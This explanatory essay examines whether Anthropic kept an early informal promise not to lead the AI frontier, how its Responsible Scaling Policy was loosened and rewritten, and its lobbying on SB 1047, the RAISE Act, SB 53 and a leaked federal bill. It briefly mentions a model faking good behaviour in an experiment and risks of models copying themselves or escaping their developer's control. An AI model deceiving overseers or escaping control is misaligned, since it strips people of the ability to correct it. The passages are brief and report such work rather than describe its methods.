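Gwern disagreed, arguing that a company can be far ahead without releasing its best work. If Anthropic and one rival each held back a stronger model, and a newcomer spent $10 billion to match the products they were selling, they would respond by cutting prices or releasing the stronger models. Nobody would then think the attempt worth the money, and the two leaders could stay ahead without hurrying each other. Other commenters doubted that investors would put billions into a company that had resolved never to sell a substantially better product than its main competitor. Gwern replied that OpenAI had raised tens of billions while advising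 investors to think of the money "in the spirit of a donation".

Gwern's version shows that the two statements need not conflict, but it also means Anthropic's restraint would do less to slow AI development. A company that trains the strongest models in private still has to raise the money and buy the chips, and it still gives rivals a reason to do the same. Another commenter pieced together a simpler explanation from public information, in which Anthropic did intend to stay at the frontier without pushing it forward much, but gave up the idea in late 2022 or early 2023, after ChatGPT intensified the race. The dates fit this explanation, since Gwern's conversation took place just before ChatGPT's release and the presentation became public five months after it. If this is right, the remaining complaint is that Anthropic never told the people who were relying on the old plan.

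### The launch of Claude 3

Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March 2024 and described Opus, the largest of its three sizes, as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". It said it believed the best way to steer AI towards good outcomes was to be at the frontier, and it promised frequent updates. The programmer Simon Willison was impressed, noting in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic* (2024) that no other company had reported scores that consistently beat GPT-4, which had been out for a year.

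The comparison favored Opus because, for most of the tests, Anthropic had used the original GPT-4 from March 2023, although OpenAI had since released an improved version, GPT-4 Turbo. A LessWrong member who collected the published scores found that the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on every test with results for both. Anthropic had acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer model. Another commenter tested Opus and GPT-4 Turbo on 267 of the New York Times's Connections word puzzles, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 to Opus's 27.3. Opus may still have led on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions for which nobody had published the newer GPT-4 models' results. It also did better in daily use than its scores suggested. One person who had written that Opus did not substantially advance the frontier tried it for a day, found it noticeably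 better at coding and mathematics, and conceded that it had moved the frontier a little.

One critic argued that the announcement was misleading whether or not Opus outperformed its rivals. If it didn't, Anthropic should not have claimed better results, and if it did, the company had misled everyone who thought it would hold back. A more charitable reader suggested that Anthropic had made a small advance and exaggerated it, as companies do, and that people shouldn't treat marketing as a statement of what its leaders believe. Habryka replied that he didn't see how anyone could hold an organisation to its word if its public claims did not count as evidence. His answer is persuasive here because Anthropic also told the commenter in private, when asked, that Claude 3 had been beyond the state of the art.

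### Did the launch speed anything up?

A defender on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the Claude 3 announcement was an advertisement, and that claiming a small lead on a few selected measures a year after GPT-4 did not speed up AI much. Most respondents to a LessWrong poll did not think that releasing Claude 3 had increased the risk from AI.

The opening post of *Anthropic AI made the right call* offered a bolder defence, that the launch might slow the race. If OpenAI clearly has the best product, investors can expect it to charge high prices, and they will give it, say, X billion dollars. If two companies have comparable products, nobody knows which will win and competition will hold prices down, so investors might give each only a third of X, reducing the total by a third. But the argument works only if competition deters investors, and there is little sign that it did. Anthropic's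 valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion three months later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic raises $65 billion at record $965 billion valuation* (2026).

Critics were thinking about how OpenAI would react. One imagined a manager there telling colleagues to move faster with their best models before too many customers switched to Claude. The critic added that they would probably switch themselves. Joseph Miller's point about perception applies here too, since a rival may respond to the headline even if the benchmarks show a near tie. Mowshowitz expected OpenAI to come under much more pressure to release GPT-5, or at least an intermediate model. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seventeen months after Claude 3. That is too slow to look like a panicked response, though it might have taken longer without Claude 3.

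The launch alone probably changed timelines very little, and keeping the promise might not have changed them much either. By Gwern's account, the promise covered only releases, so Anthropic would still have trained frontier models and raised the money to pay for them. Anthropic had also held back the first Claude, and OpenAI still rushed out ChatGPT. The dispute therefore matters more for judging whether to trust Anthropic than for estimating how much it has sped up AI.

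### Three versions of the promise

If Anthropic promised never to lead the public frontier, as Gwern understood, it kept that promise with the first Claude and Claude 2. It broke the promise with Claude 3 Opus if its own assessment of the model was right, though one could argue otherwise from the model's scores against GPT-4 Turbo. That argument is much harder to make for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released three months later, which solved 64 per cent of the problems in Anthropic's internal programming test. Opus, which the company already considered ahead of the field, solved 38 per cent.

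If Anthropic instead promised only not to advance the frontier by much, which is closer to Moskovitz's phrase, Claude 3 Opus probably did not break the promise. Whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet did depends on what counts as a meaningful advance, which nobody ever defined. One commenter could imagine people at Anthropic sincerely believing, with a little motivated reasoning, that they were keeping such a commitment, because each release advanced the frontier only slightly and none made as large an advance as GPT-4 did over GPT-3. But small advances can add up to a large one, so a promise that doesn't define how much is too much does little to restrain anyone.

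By 2026 the company was clearly following a different rule. It gave only selected users access to its Mythos model, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Fortune reported that Anthropic was waiting until it had safeguards that would make it harder for hackers to misuse the model. A company that had promised not to get ahead would have waited for its rivals to catch up, so the rule was different even though the restricted release looks like a return to 2022. Some forum members prefer the newer rule because a company that only promises not to lead can release something dangerous as soon as a competitor has done so, whereas under the Responsible Scaling Policy a competitor's release was no excuse.

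One account is that Anthropic never made such a promise, so no release broke one. This fits everything Anthropic had published by the time of Claude 3, and even the critic who called the announcement misleading agreed that the company had never publicly said it would not push the frontier. One newcomer to the argument also thought it obvious that no business with hundreds of staff and billions in investment would keep such a promise for long. Habryka, too, had expected Anthropic to break it, but he recalled that various early investors and collaborators had believed in it, and that it had seemed more realistic before ChatGPT showed how much money was at stake.

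Anthropic could still be at fault for not correcting a misunderstanding that may have helped it attract engineers and investors. A defender saw no evidence that Anthropic had deliberately encouraged the belief or gained much from it. The gain is hard to measure, but the company could easily have corrected the record in March 2024, when the issue was being widely argued on the forums and several people were asking it to. Three months later, the contributor who had written about the mood in 2022 was still complaining that Anthropic had not clarified its commitments.

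The most likely explanation is that Anthropic intended to stay behind the public frontier in 2022, that Amodei described this firmly enough for two well-informed listeners to take it as policy, and that the company dropped the idea after ChatGPT without telling them. The published documents don't show whether he presented it as a plan or as a promise. Messages or notes from those conversations, or a direct answer from Amodei about what he told Moskovitz, might show which it was.

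## What became of Anthropic's own promise to stop if necessary?

When critics complained that Anthropic had gone back on a promise not to lead the frontier, employees often pointed them to a different, written promise. Evan Hubinger wrote in March 2024 that the company would "scale and deploy only within the confines of the RSP", its Responsible Scaling Policy. A critic commenting on Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) recalled more than a dozen occasions on which employees had said that the policy bound Anthropic against future temptation and had urged the critic to hold the company to it. Anthropic removed that constraint in February 2026.

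### How the policy was meant to work

Anthropic issued the first version on 19 September 2023, drawing on ideas from the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's non-profit. It consisted of if-then rules. Anthropic listed capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. It promised to test for them after every fourfold increase in the effective computing power behind its models, or after three months of other improvements. The tests had to give warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in computing power short of those capabilities.

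A model that reached one of these thresholds needed a stricter set of safeguards, which Anthropic called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 applied to the chatbots of 2023. ASL-3 required stronger barriers to misuse and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Anthropic left ASL-4 and the levels above it largely undefined, but it promised to write the tests for ASL-4 before it trained its first ASL-3 model, and to do the same for each later level.

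Anthropic originally wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when scaling outruns safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. It also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. Customers would keep the models they already had while the company worked on the missing safeguards.

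The policy had a political purpose too. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped rivals would copy the rules and that a model crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments to act. It already suspected in 2023 that no company could meet the highest levels alone, but it hoped governments would be helping by the time models got that far.

### A pause done right, or permission to carry on?

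In October 2023 Hubinger called policies of this kind "pauses done right". He argued that an RSP names both the danger that triggers a stop and the safeguards that end it, while a general moratorium leaves open what must happen before work can resume. A company could also commit to an RSP before any dangerous model existed, when it would give up little by doing so, and governments could later make the same rules compulsory.

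Critics worried because Anthropic gave up so little by making the promise. Siméon Campos, who runs the French non-profit SaferAI, objected that Anthropic had not said how much risk it considered acceptable, the first step in risk management in other industries. He also disliked the name "responsible scaling" because it assumes that scaling can be responsible. Oliver Habryka and others likewise thought the policy made continuing to scale look like the careful choice.

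When Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, lobbied for a halt, he was told that few people agreed with him. In a 2023 forum post, he and Gabe said people kept telling them they were a minority because most of the safety community had accepted that there was a safe way to continue. They accused supporters of RSPs of letting the policies "safety-wash scaling" while privately believing that a saner world would stop. On a podcast that month, Amodei described an indefinite pause as one extreme of a spectrum, with building as fast as possible at the other. He had some sympathy for the fear behind it but said the position didn't make much sense to him.

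The post was poorly received. The most popular reply pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15. That answers the accusation of lying, but honest campaigning could still give politicians the wrong impression. Another reader, who did not share the pair's hostility, explained that the two might distrust the policy itself because Anthropic had just accepted a promise of $4 billion from Amazon and would itself decide whether a model had reached ASL-3.

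### Looser rules, 2024 and 2025

Anthropic replaced the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 15 October 2024, and the changelog in the July 2026 edition lists the changes. Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and left the sixfold buffer to informal estimates. A model that could copy itself and survive without human help would now trigger more testing, but not automatically trigger stricter safeguards. Anthropic also tightened the policy in one respect, by adding a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

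Some of this was sensible. Anthropic said the three-month deadline had made its teams test often rather than well. It also admitted in its public log of the policy that it had fallen short of the old rules. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed better tracking and more flexible rules.

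The changelog entry for that version omitted two other changes. Anthropic had dropped its promises to prepare financially for a pause and to define each level's tests in advance. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, drew attention to both changes in a late 2025 essay arguing that Anthropic is untrustworthy unless its governance changes. Anthropic did not acknowledge dropping the second promise until March 2025, as part of a later revision. The first promise would have made a pause affordable, but Anthropic has never listed its removal among its changes.

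The third revision came on 14 May 2025, a week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards. The new text no longer required the company to protect its weights from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that a would-be bioterrorist was much more likely to trick the public model than to get an employee to steal the weights. That is a reasonable argument, but Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who has worked with the company, thought the change might significantly reduce security. The timing also looks bad, because Anthropic lowered the standard just before it had to meet it.

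Anthropic kept the central promise throughout these revisions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

### Version 3

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were getting close to the threshold for automating AI research. On 10 February the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that it was increasingly hard to rule out with confidence that it had, and that the judgment was more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later it published version 3, a complete rewrite.

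Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) divides the old rules into two lists. One sets out what the whole industry should do as models become more dangerous, and the other sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals. For a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, the industry list calls for a strong argument that even spies backed by a leading state could not use a stolen copy to cause a catastrophe, and for safeguards that would hold against the company's own chief executive. On its own list, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, test its models more thoroughly, and keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, which AI would search for signs of trouble. Anthropic could complete these substantial projects without meeting the standard it recommends for the whole industry.

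| | Before February 2026 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for dangerous models | Anthropic commits "not to train or deploy" without them | On industry-wide safeguards: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Stopping | The system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards lag | Anthropic will "delay AI development and deployment as needed", but only in two situations |

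Anthropic will delay if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all the competitors at that level have made a good case for their own safety, and its own precautions are worse than theirs. Unlike the original promise, these conditions don't cover a close race against a less careful rival, where the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

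Some readers took the new version to mean that Anthropic could no longer stop in other circumstances. The company corrected them in April, saying that it had always been free to pause whenever it thought fit. In the July edition, it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases not on the list. But any company is free to pause, and the old policy mattered because it was supposed to require Anthropic to pause if necessary.

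In place of the old obligation, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It calls the goals public targets rather than hard commitments, and grades its own progress. It has met some of them early. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, by October 2026 it had built an automated system for finding holes in its biological-weapons filters, a goal it had set for January 2027. To meet that goal, it had to show that the system found more holes than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them.

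### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic gave three reasons. Its thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

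Politics had also shifted towards competitiveness and growth, so the evidence was not leading to the government action the plan relied on. Critics who blame Anthropic's own lobbying for some of that inaction find this reason hard to accept.

The company also now expected to be unable to meet the higher levels. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 as easy to meet, but it said that would have gone against the purpose of the policy. It deserves some credit for weakening the rule openly instead of keeping it in name only.

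Anthropic's reasoning was that if a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. An executive, speaking to Time magazine, questioned whether it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

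Anthropic knew about nearly all of these problems in 2023. It expected that it might be unable to meet the highest levels alone, and it already had competitors. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky pointed out that the policy had always allowed for revision and had included a specific warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He granted that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise. Outside experts got that impression, including Williams and Freund, whose commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the think tank GovAI, describes the old policy as containing a commitment to pause.

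The escape clause makes it hard to say that Anthropic broke the letter of its policy. It does not excuse employees who told critics that the policy bound the company, since a promise that lapses when rivals don't join in is far from binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw broken commitments, and he asked why any other company should now make one. In a closer reading of the new text, he complained that it had no hard commitments left, only soft ones and aspirations. He is nearly right. Anthropic does say flatly that it will publish the reports and will delay in its two situations, but its board can rewrite those promises too.

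### Could anyone else make it stop?

Samin asks who inside Anthropic would decide to halt, and on what evidence. In 2023 the company wrote that if making AI safe proved extremely hard, it would sound the alarm and perhaps press for a halt to AI progress, and that it would act as though the problem might be that hard until it had good evidence otherwise. Samin found no account of how the company would recognise that situation or what it would then do. In December 2024 Hubinger took a model's faking of good behaviour in an experiment as a sign that the problem was not easy. Seven months later Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would be unable to control the technology. Both statements can be true, since a hard problem may still be soluble, but without a stated procedure the decision to halt depends on how optimistic Amodei is.

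The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect a majority of Anthropic's board, is supposed to provide a check on him. Samin doubted that it had much power in practice. An unpublished agreement with investors might prevent the trust's directors from dismissing the chief executive, and even some people at the company were unsure what the trust could do. He found no sign that Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder whom the trustees had put on the board, cared much about catastrophic risk from AI.

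The record since then partly supports him. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post on the company's charter, counted seven board seats in October 2026, before the share sale. The trust was entitled to fill four, but one of those was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. The charter gives the chief executive, Dario, the deciding vote in a tie, so the trust's directors could not outvote him while the seat stayed empty, even if all three agreed. They were Hastings, Chris Liddell, a former Microsoft finance chief, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. They have plenty of experience running large organisations, but none of them made his name in AI safety.

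The trustees choose their own successors, which protects them from investors. But their governing agreement is not public, and loops presumes it lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. The share sale also weakened the trust. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that a special class of share lets the founders overrule the trust if employees side with them, and that the trust would take charge only after enough founders had left.

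Anthropic has also given the trust some real powers. Since April 2026, the trustees have been able to demand an outside review of a risk report. They must approve the reviewers, and they receive regular briefings. More importantly, the board and the trust must both approve a risk report if the case for proceeding depends heavily on the argument that rivals are creating the same risk anyway. Normally, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a model is safe enough to proceed. Anthropic used the argument about rivals to justify version 3, so the trust may one day have to rule on it. However, the board can change the policy without the trustees' approval, as long as it consults them first.

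Employees could also restrain the company, by refusing to work or warning the public. Samin recounts that Anthropic once asked some departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and not to reveal that they had signed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied in 2024 that signatories were free to say they had signed, that some agreements had been unclear on this point, and that the company would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. Neel Nanda, who had signed one, said his had been perfectly explicit on this point, though Anthropic had since released him from it. The company's current policy rules out any agreement that would stop people raising safety concerns.

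Samin's most damaging claim is that the wording of the RSP does not affect what Anthropic's leaders decide. Samin attributes this to anonymous sources who know the leaders' thinking. The claim goes too far, because Anthropic built filters for biological and chemical weapons content to meet ASL-3, and it might otherwise have built them later or not at all.

### The threshold arrives

Defenders of version 3 say that fixed rules written in 2023 were bound to be wrong, and that a company does more good by publishing its reasoning and letting outsiders check it. One defender told critics on LessWrong that documenting the risks, saying what the industry needs and paying for outside evaluation are exactly what a company should do if it wants regulation. Version 3 faced its first big test within nine months.

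Version 3's most important threshold was the point where AI systems doing AI research compress two years of progress into one. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not a doubling of researchers' productivity. In July, it added that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Both refinements ruled out readings under which a model would have crossed the threshold sooner. Anthropic said it was trying to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and that this had proved difficult to define.

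In August Anthropic reported that it was still below the threshold. The evaluation group METR, which had access to the private version of that report, disagreed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, the private figures implied that progress had sped up 1.97 times, although most of the researchers on both sides leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not quite been reached.

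On 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it had now met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Unlike the old system, the new one let readers see that an outside group, METR, had challenged the company's assessment. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that the information could help other developers go faster. That is a legitimate worry for anyone who fears acceleration, but the redactions also limit what the public can learn from the review.

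Meeting the threshold triggered the company's own list of projects but did not oblige Anthropic to stop, and Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Its promise to delay if it was clearly ahead would apply only if it had clear evidence that OpenAI, Google and everyone else were well behind. Under the old policy, a dramatic acceleration in AI research was also a threshold, and crossing it would have required safeguards that Anthropic has said it might be unable to build alone. The old threshold was worded differently, so it is uncertain whether it would have applied in November 2026. If it had, Anthropic would have had to prove that its safeguards were good enough, stop training, or change the rule just before its share sale.

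Anthropic's withdrawal of the promise is the best evidence for the critics' complaint that a promise does not restrain a company that can change it as soon as it becomes hard to keep. The old policy led to useful work while that work was easy to do, but Anthropic withdrew the promise before it could require a real sacrifice. When Anthropic listed the policy's successes, it named better filters, imitation by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and laws that require companies to publish similar frameworks. It did not mention that the policy had ever made it stop training a model.

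Anthropic has sometimes held back without a rule forcing it to. Amodei said in October that the company had delayed its Mythos model for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). At the end of November, it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Both decisions concerned releases, but the original promise also covered training. A company that keeps training can use its unreleased models to build the next ones.

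## Has Anthropic helped or hindered laws that would slow AI?

Anthropic says it would achieve little by stopping alone, because less careful rivals would continue. A law would bind those rivals too, so the company's response to proposed laws is a fair measure of how much it wants to be slowed down. Critics say it praises regulation in general but works to weaken particular bills. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei credits Anthropic with helping to pass safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

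These bills differ mainly in whether they gave a government the power to stop a company before a disaster, and Anthropic has objected to that power more than to anything else in them. None of the bills directly limited the pace of AI development.

### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Each developer would have had to write a safety plan and say when it would shut a model down. The plan would have had to include tests that gave "reasonable assurance" against mass casualties or damage above $500 million. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance. If a developer's plan was grossly inadequate, the attorney general could have sued before anyone was harmed, and a court could have ordered the developer to delete the model.

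On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told the committee handling the bill that it did not support the current text, and listed the changes that would win its support. Under these changes, companies would decide what went into their own plans. The state could act before any harm only if a company failed to publish or follow its plan, lied about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, courts would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer was liable. Anthropic also wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division, narrow the protections for whistleblowers, and give companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report safety incidents. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so regulators might well demand the wrong ones. Its own scaling policy had turned out to be full of ambiguities when the company first applied it to a product.

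A LessWrong post, *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, agreed with some of the cuts but said that the state's power to sue early was both the bill's main means of preventing a catastrophe and the main way the state might impose pointless costs. The post expressed uncertainty about whether the original bill would do more good than harm, and predicted that with all of Anthropic's changes it would do much less good and much less harm.

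A commenter explained why liability is a poor substitute. A company worth $5 billion can pay for $1 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it a reason to be careful. But it cannot pay for $400 billion of damage, so it has no more reason to avoid that than any other loss that would bankrupt it. Liability is therefore least effective at deterring the very large disasters that Anthropic says worry it most. Another reader suggested compulsory insurance, which might help with disasters that would not bankrupt the insurer.

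*California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) reports that Wiener accepted many of the changes and called them "very reasonable". The amended bill removed the Frontier Model Division and much of the state's power to act before harm occurred, although the attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction. Anthropic did not get the changes it wanted on whistleblowers or reporting deadlines.

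On 21 August, Amodei then wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that Anthropic thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. He also set out the company's remaining worries, and he never asked Newsom to sign the bill.

Both sides still cite this letter. Defenders see a frontier company telling the governor that a safety bill was probably worth having while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom for a veto the next day, and House Science Committee Democrats (2024) had just written that the amended bill still had substantial problems. Anthropic had also promised support only if it got every amendment, so it gave more than it had offered. Critics see lukewarm approval from a company that had first helped to weaken the bill. Both readings are accurate. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, so neither the weakening nor the approval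 changed the law, and he would probably have vetoed a stronger bill too.

The letter's timing is harder to defend. Amodei warned that serious misuse could be one to three years away, but thought detailed rules might make sense only in two to three years. One reader of the July letter had already objected that governments take years to build a competent agency, so they need to start before they know exactly what to require. Amodei called for binding rules in June 2026, roughly on the letter's schedule, but California had not spent the intervening two years building the agency that Anthropic had asked it to drop.

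### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, which President Trump supported. Amodei argued against it in the New York Times and asked for federal transparency rules instead, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported. He took this position publicly even though the freeze would have spared Anthropic and its rivals from state regulation.

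The same month, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which applied to developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. The bill would have required them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, publicly listed the company's concerns about the bill without opposing it outright. He thought the bill's definition of a safety incident was so broad that companies would report trivia, and he wanted companies to have a chance to correct faults before the state penalised them. He warned that fines of millions of dollars for "minor, technical violations" posed a real risk to smaller companies.

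Alex Bores, the assembly member who wrote the bill, called parts of this misleading. Courts typically reserve the largest fines for severe violations, banks already report cyberattacks within 72 hours, and no small company spends $100 million on training. Anthropic had accepted the last point a year earlier, when Amodei told Newsom that SB 1047, which had a similar threshold, would largely exempt smaller players. Clark's complaint about vague definitions was reasonable, but the warning about small companies repeated a standard argument of the bill's opponents, and Anthropic had reason to know that argument was weak.

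Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's newer law and removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the result. Amodei's claim to have helped pass RAISE is fair for this version. Anthropic had criticised the earlier, stronger version when its support would have been most useful, though nobody has shown that Clark's comments influenced Hochul.

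### California's SB 53

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, dropped the idea of stopping a model in advance. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, noting that it would legally require practices that Anthropic and other frontier companies already followed. Newsom signed it that month.

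Much of SB 53 resembles what Anthropic asked for in July 2024, including the 15 days for reporting incidents. But it lacks the liability for catastrophes that Anthropic then called the core of its proposal. Amodei had warned Newsom that if the law required only transparency, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval. SB 53 adds fines, but they enforce only what a company has chosen to promise. Five months later, the law did not stop Anthropic from dropping its voluntary commitment to pause, because a company can rewrite its own framework.

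The endorsement required little new work from Anthropic, but it set the company apart from other major developers, none of which had backed the bill. OpenAI had asked California to treat companies that signed up to federal or European arrangements as already compliant. Anthropic's support made it harder for opponents to say that the rules were unworkable.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compared state bills, found that the strictest had failed while those mirroring industry practice had become law. Anthropic can cite this as evidence that it was realistic about what could pass. Critics can answer that bills fail partly because companies, including Anthropic, object to them.

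### The draft federal bill

By June 2026 Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough. He argued that frontier models should be tested like aircraft and that the government should be able to block dangerous ones. Anthropic (2026) detailed the proposals in its Advanced AI Framework, and Amodei promised substantial money to promote them. The same month, OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules, which included severe-risk evaluations and outside audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the OpenAI blueprint's most important requirements relied on evaluation methods that did not yet exist.

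In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would have the government license the organisations that check AI companies' work. Meanwhile, Punchbowl reported, as relayed by Newsquawk, that senators from both parties had almost agreed on a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic wanted companies to disclose their risks publicly but objected to giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to seek injunctions. The report relied on unnamed sources, but the objection is consistent with Anthropic's earlier letters.

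On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic's framework had listed a fourth danger, the use of AI to speed up AI research. The draft dealt with this elsewhere but did not make it a ground for blocking a model.

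Anthropic said in a statement carried by Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) that the bill represented the proposals in its framework. The draft was weaker than the framework on several points, as Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) shows.

| | Framework, June 2026 | Leaked draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Congress should override them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
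| Evaluators | Published standards, and possibly licences, ratings and random assignment | Evaluators certify themselves and register with the Commerce Department |
| Updating the rules | An agency reviews who is covered each year and could write further rules | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |
| Blocking a model | Several options, including emergency orders that lapse unless a court upholds them | Commerce must persuade a federal court, which gives its view no deference |

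Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic had warned of the same thing in its framework, calling it "evaluator shopping". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the court would have to weigh the harm a blocking order might do to the developer and its users, without being told to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The draft also barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that blocking a model would probably be harder than under existing law.

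Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would override much the same state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had already judged the longer draft behind the FRONTIER Act to be harmful on balance for that reason. But Anthropic wanted states to give up their powers in exchange for a weaker federal regime that only Congress could strengthen. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic had said that regulators should be able to update rules as the technology changed. Hashim does credit Anthropic's draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

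### Cimino's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics that weekend. He said the company had written its framework as legislation because congressional offices had asked what that would look like, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted. He said some of the company's ideas, including Amodei's on pacing, were so new that it had not yet worked out how to write them into law.

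He said Anthropic still favoured overriding state laws only narrowly and in return for a very strong national standard. Some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that left every state free to regulate, so any workable proposal had to offer them something. He conceded that the wording was not precise enough and promised to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models.

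He defended the role of the courts. He said the power to halt a model is substantial and a government could abuse it, so a judge should apply a meaningful test, but not one so demanding that nobody would ever use the power. He compared the procedure to the emergency orders courts already issue over dangerous workplaces. The damage thresholds came from California law, and he agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them.

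Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the reply on state laws was better than standing by the draft but still unacceptable, because the draft was not a very strong national standard. He flatly rejected Cimino's defence of the court procedure. A workplace hazard is an ordinary danger, whereas losing control of an AI system might be irreversible, so the government should be able to take a model down before arguing the case in court. Commerce would also rely heavily on evidence from an evaluator chosen by the company under investigation. The FRONTIER Act had attracted sponsors from both parties with stronger terms, which weakens Cimino's point about winning votes.

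Anthropic has reason to fear that officials will act arbitrarily. Just Security noted that the government singled out Anthropic's models for export controls in 2026, after the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Mowshowitz also takes the danger of abuse seriously, and thinks a formal power that companies could quickly challenge would be safer than improvised orders.

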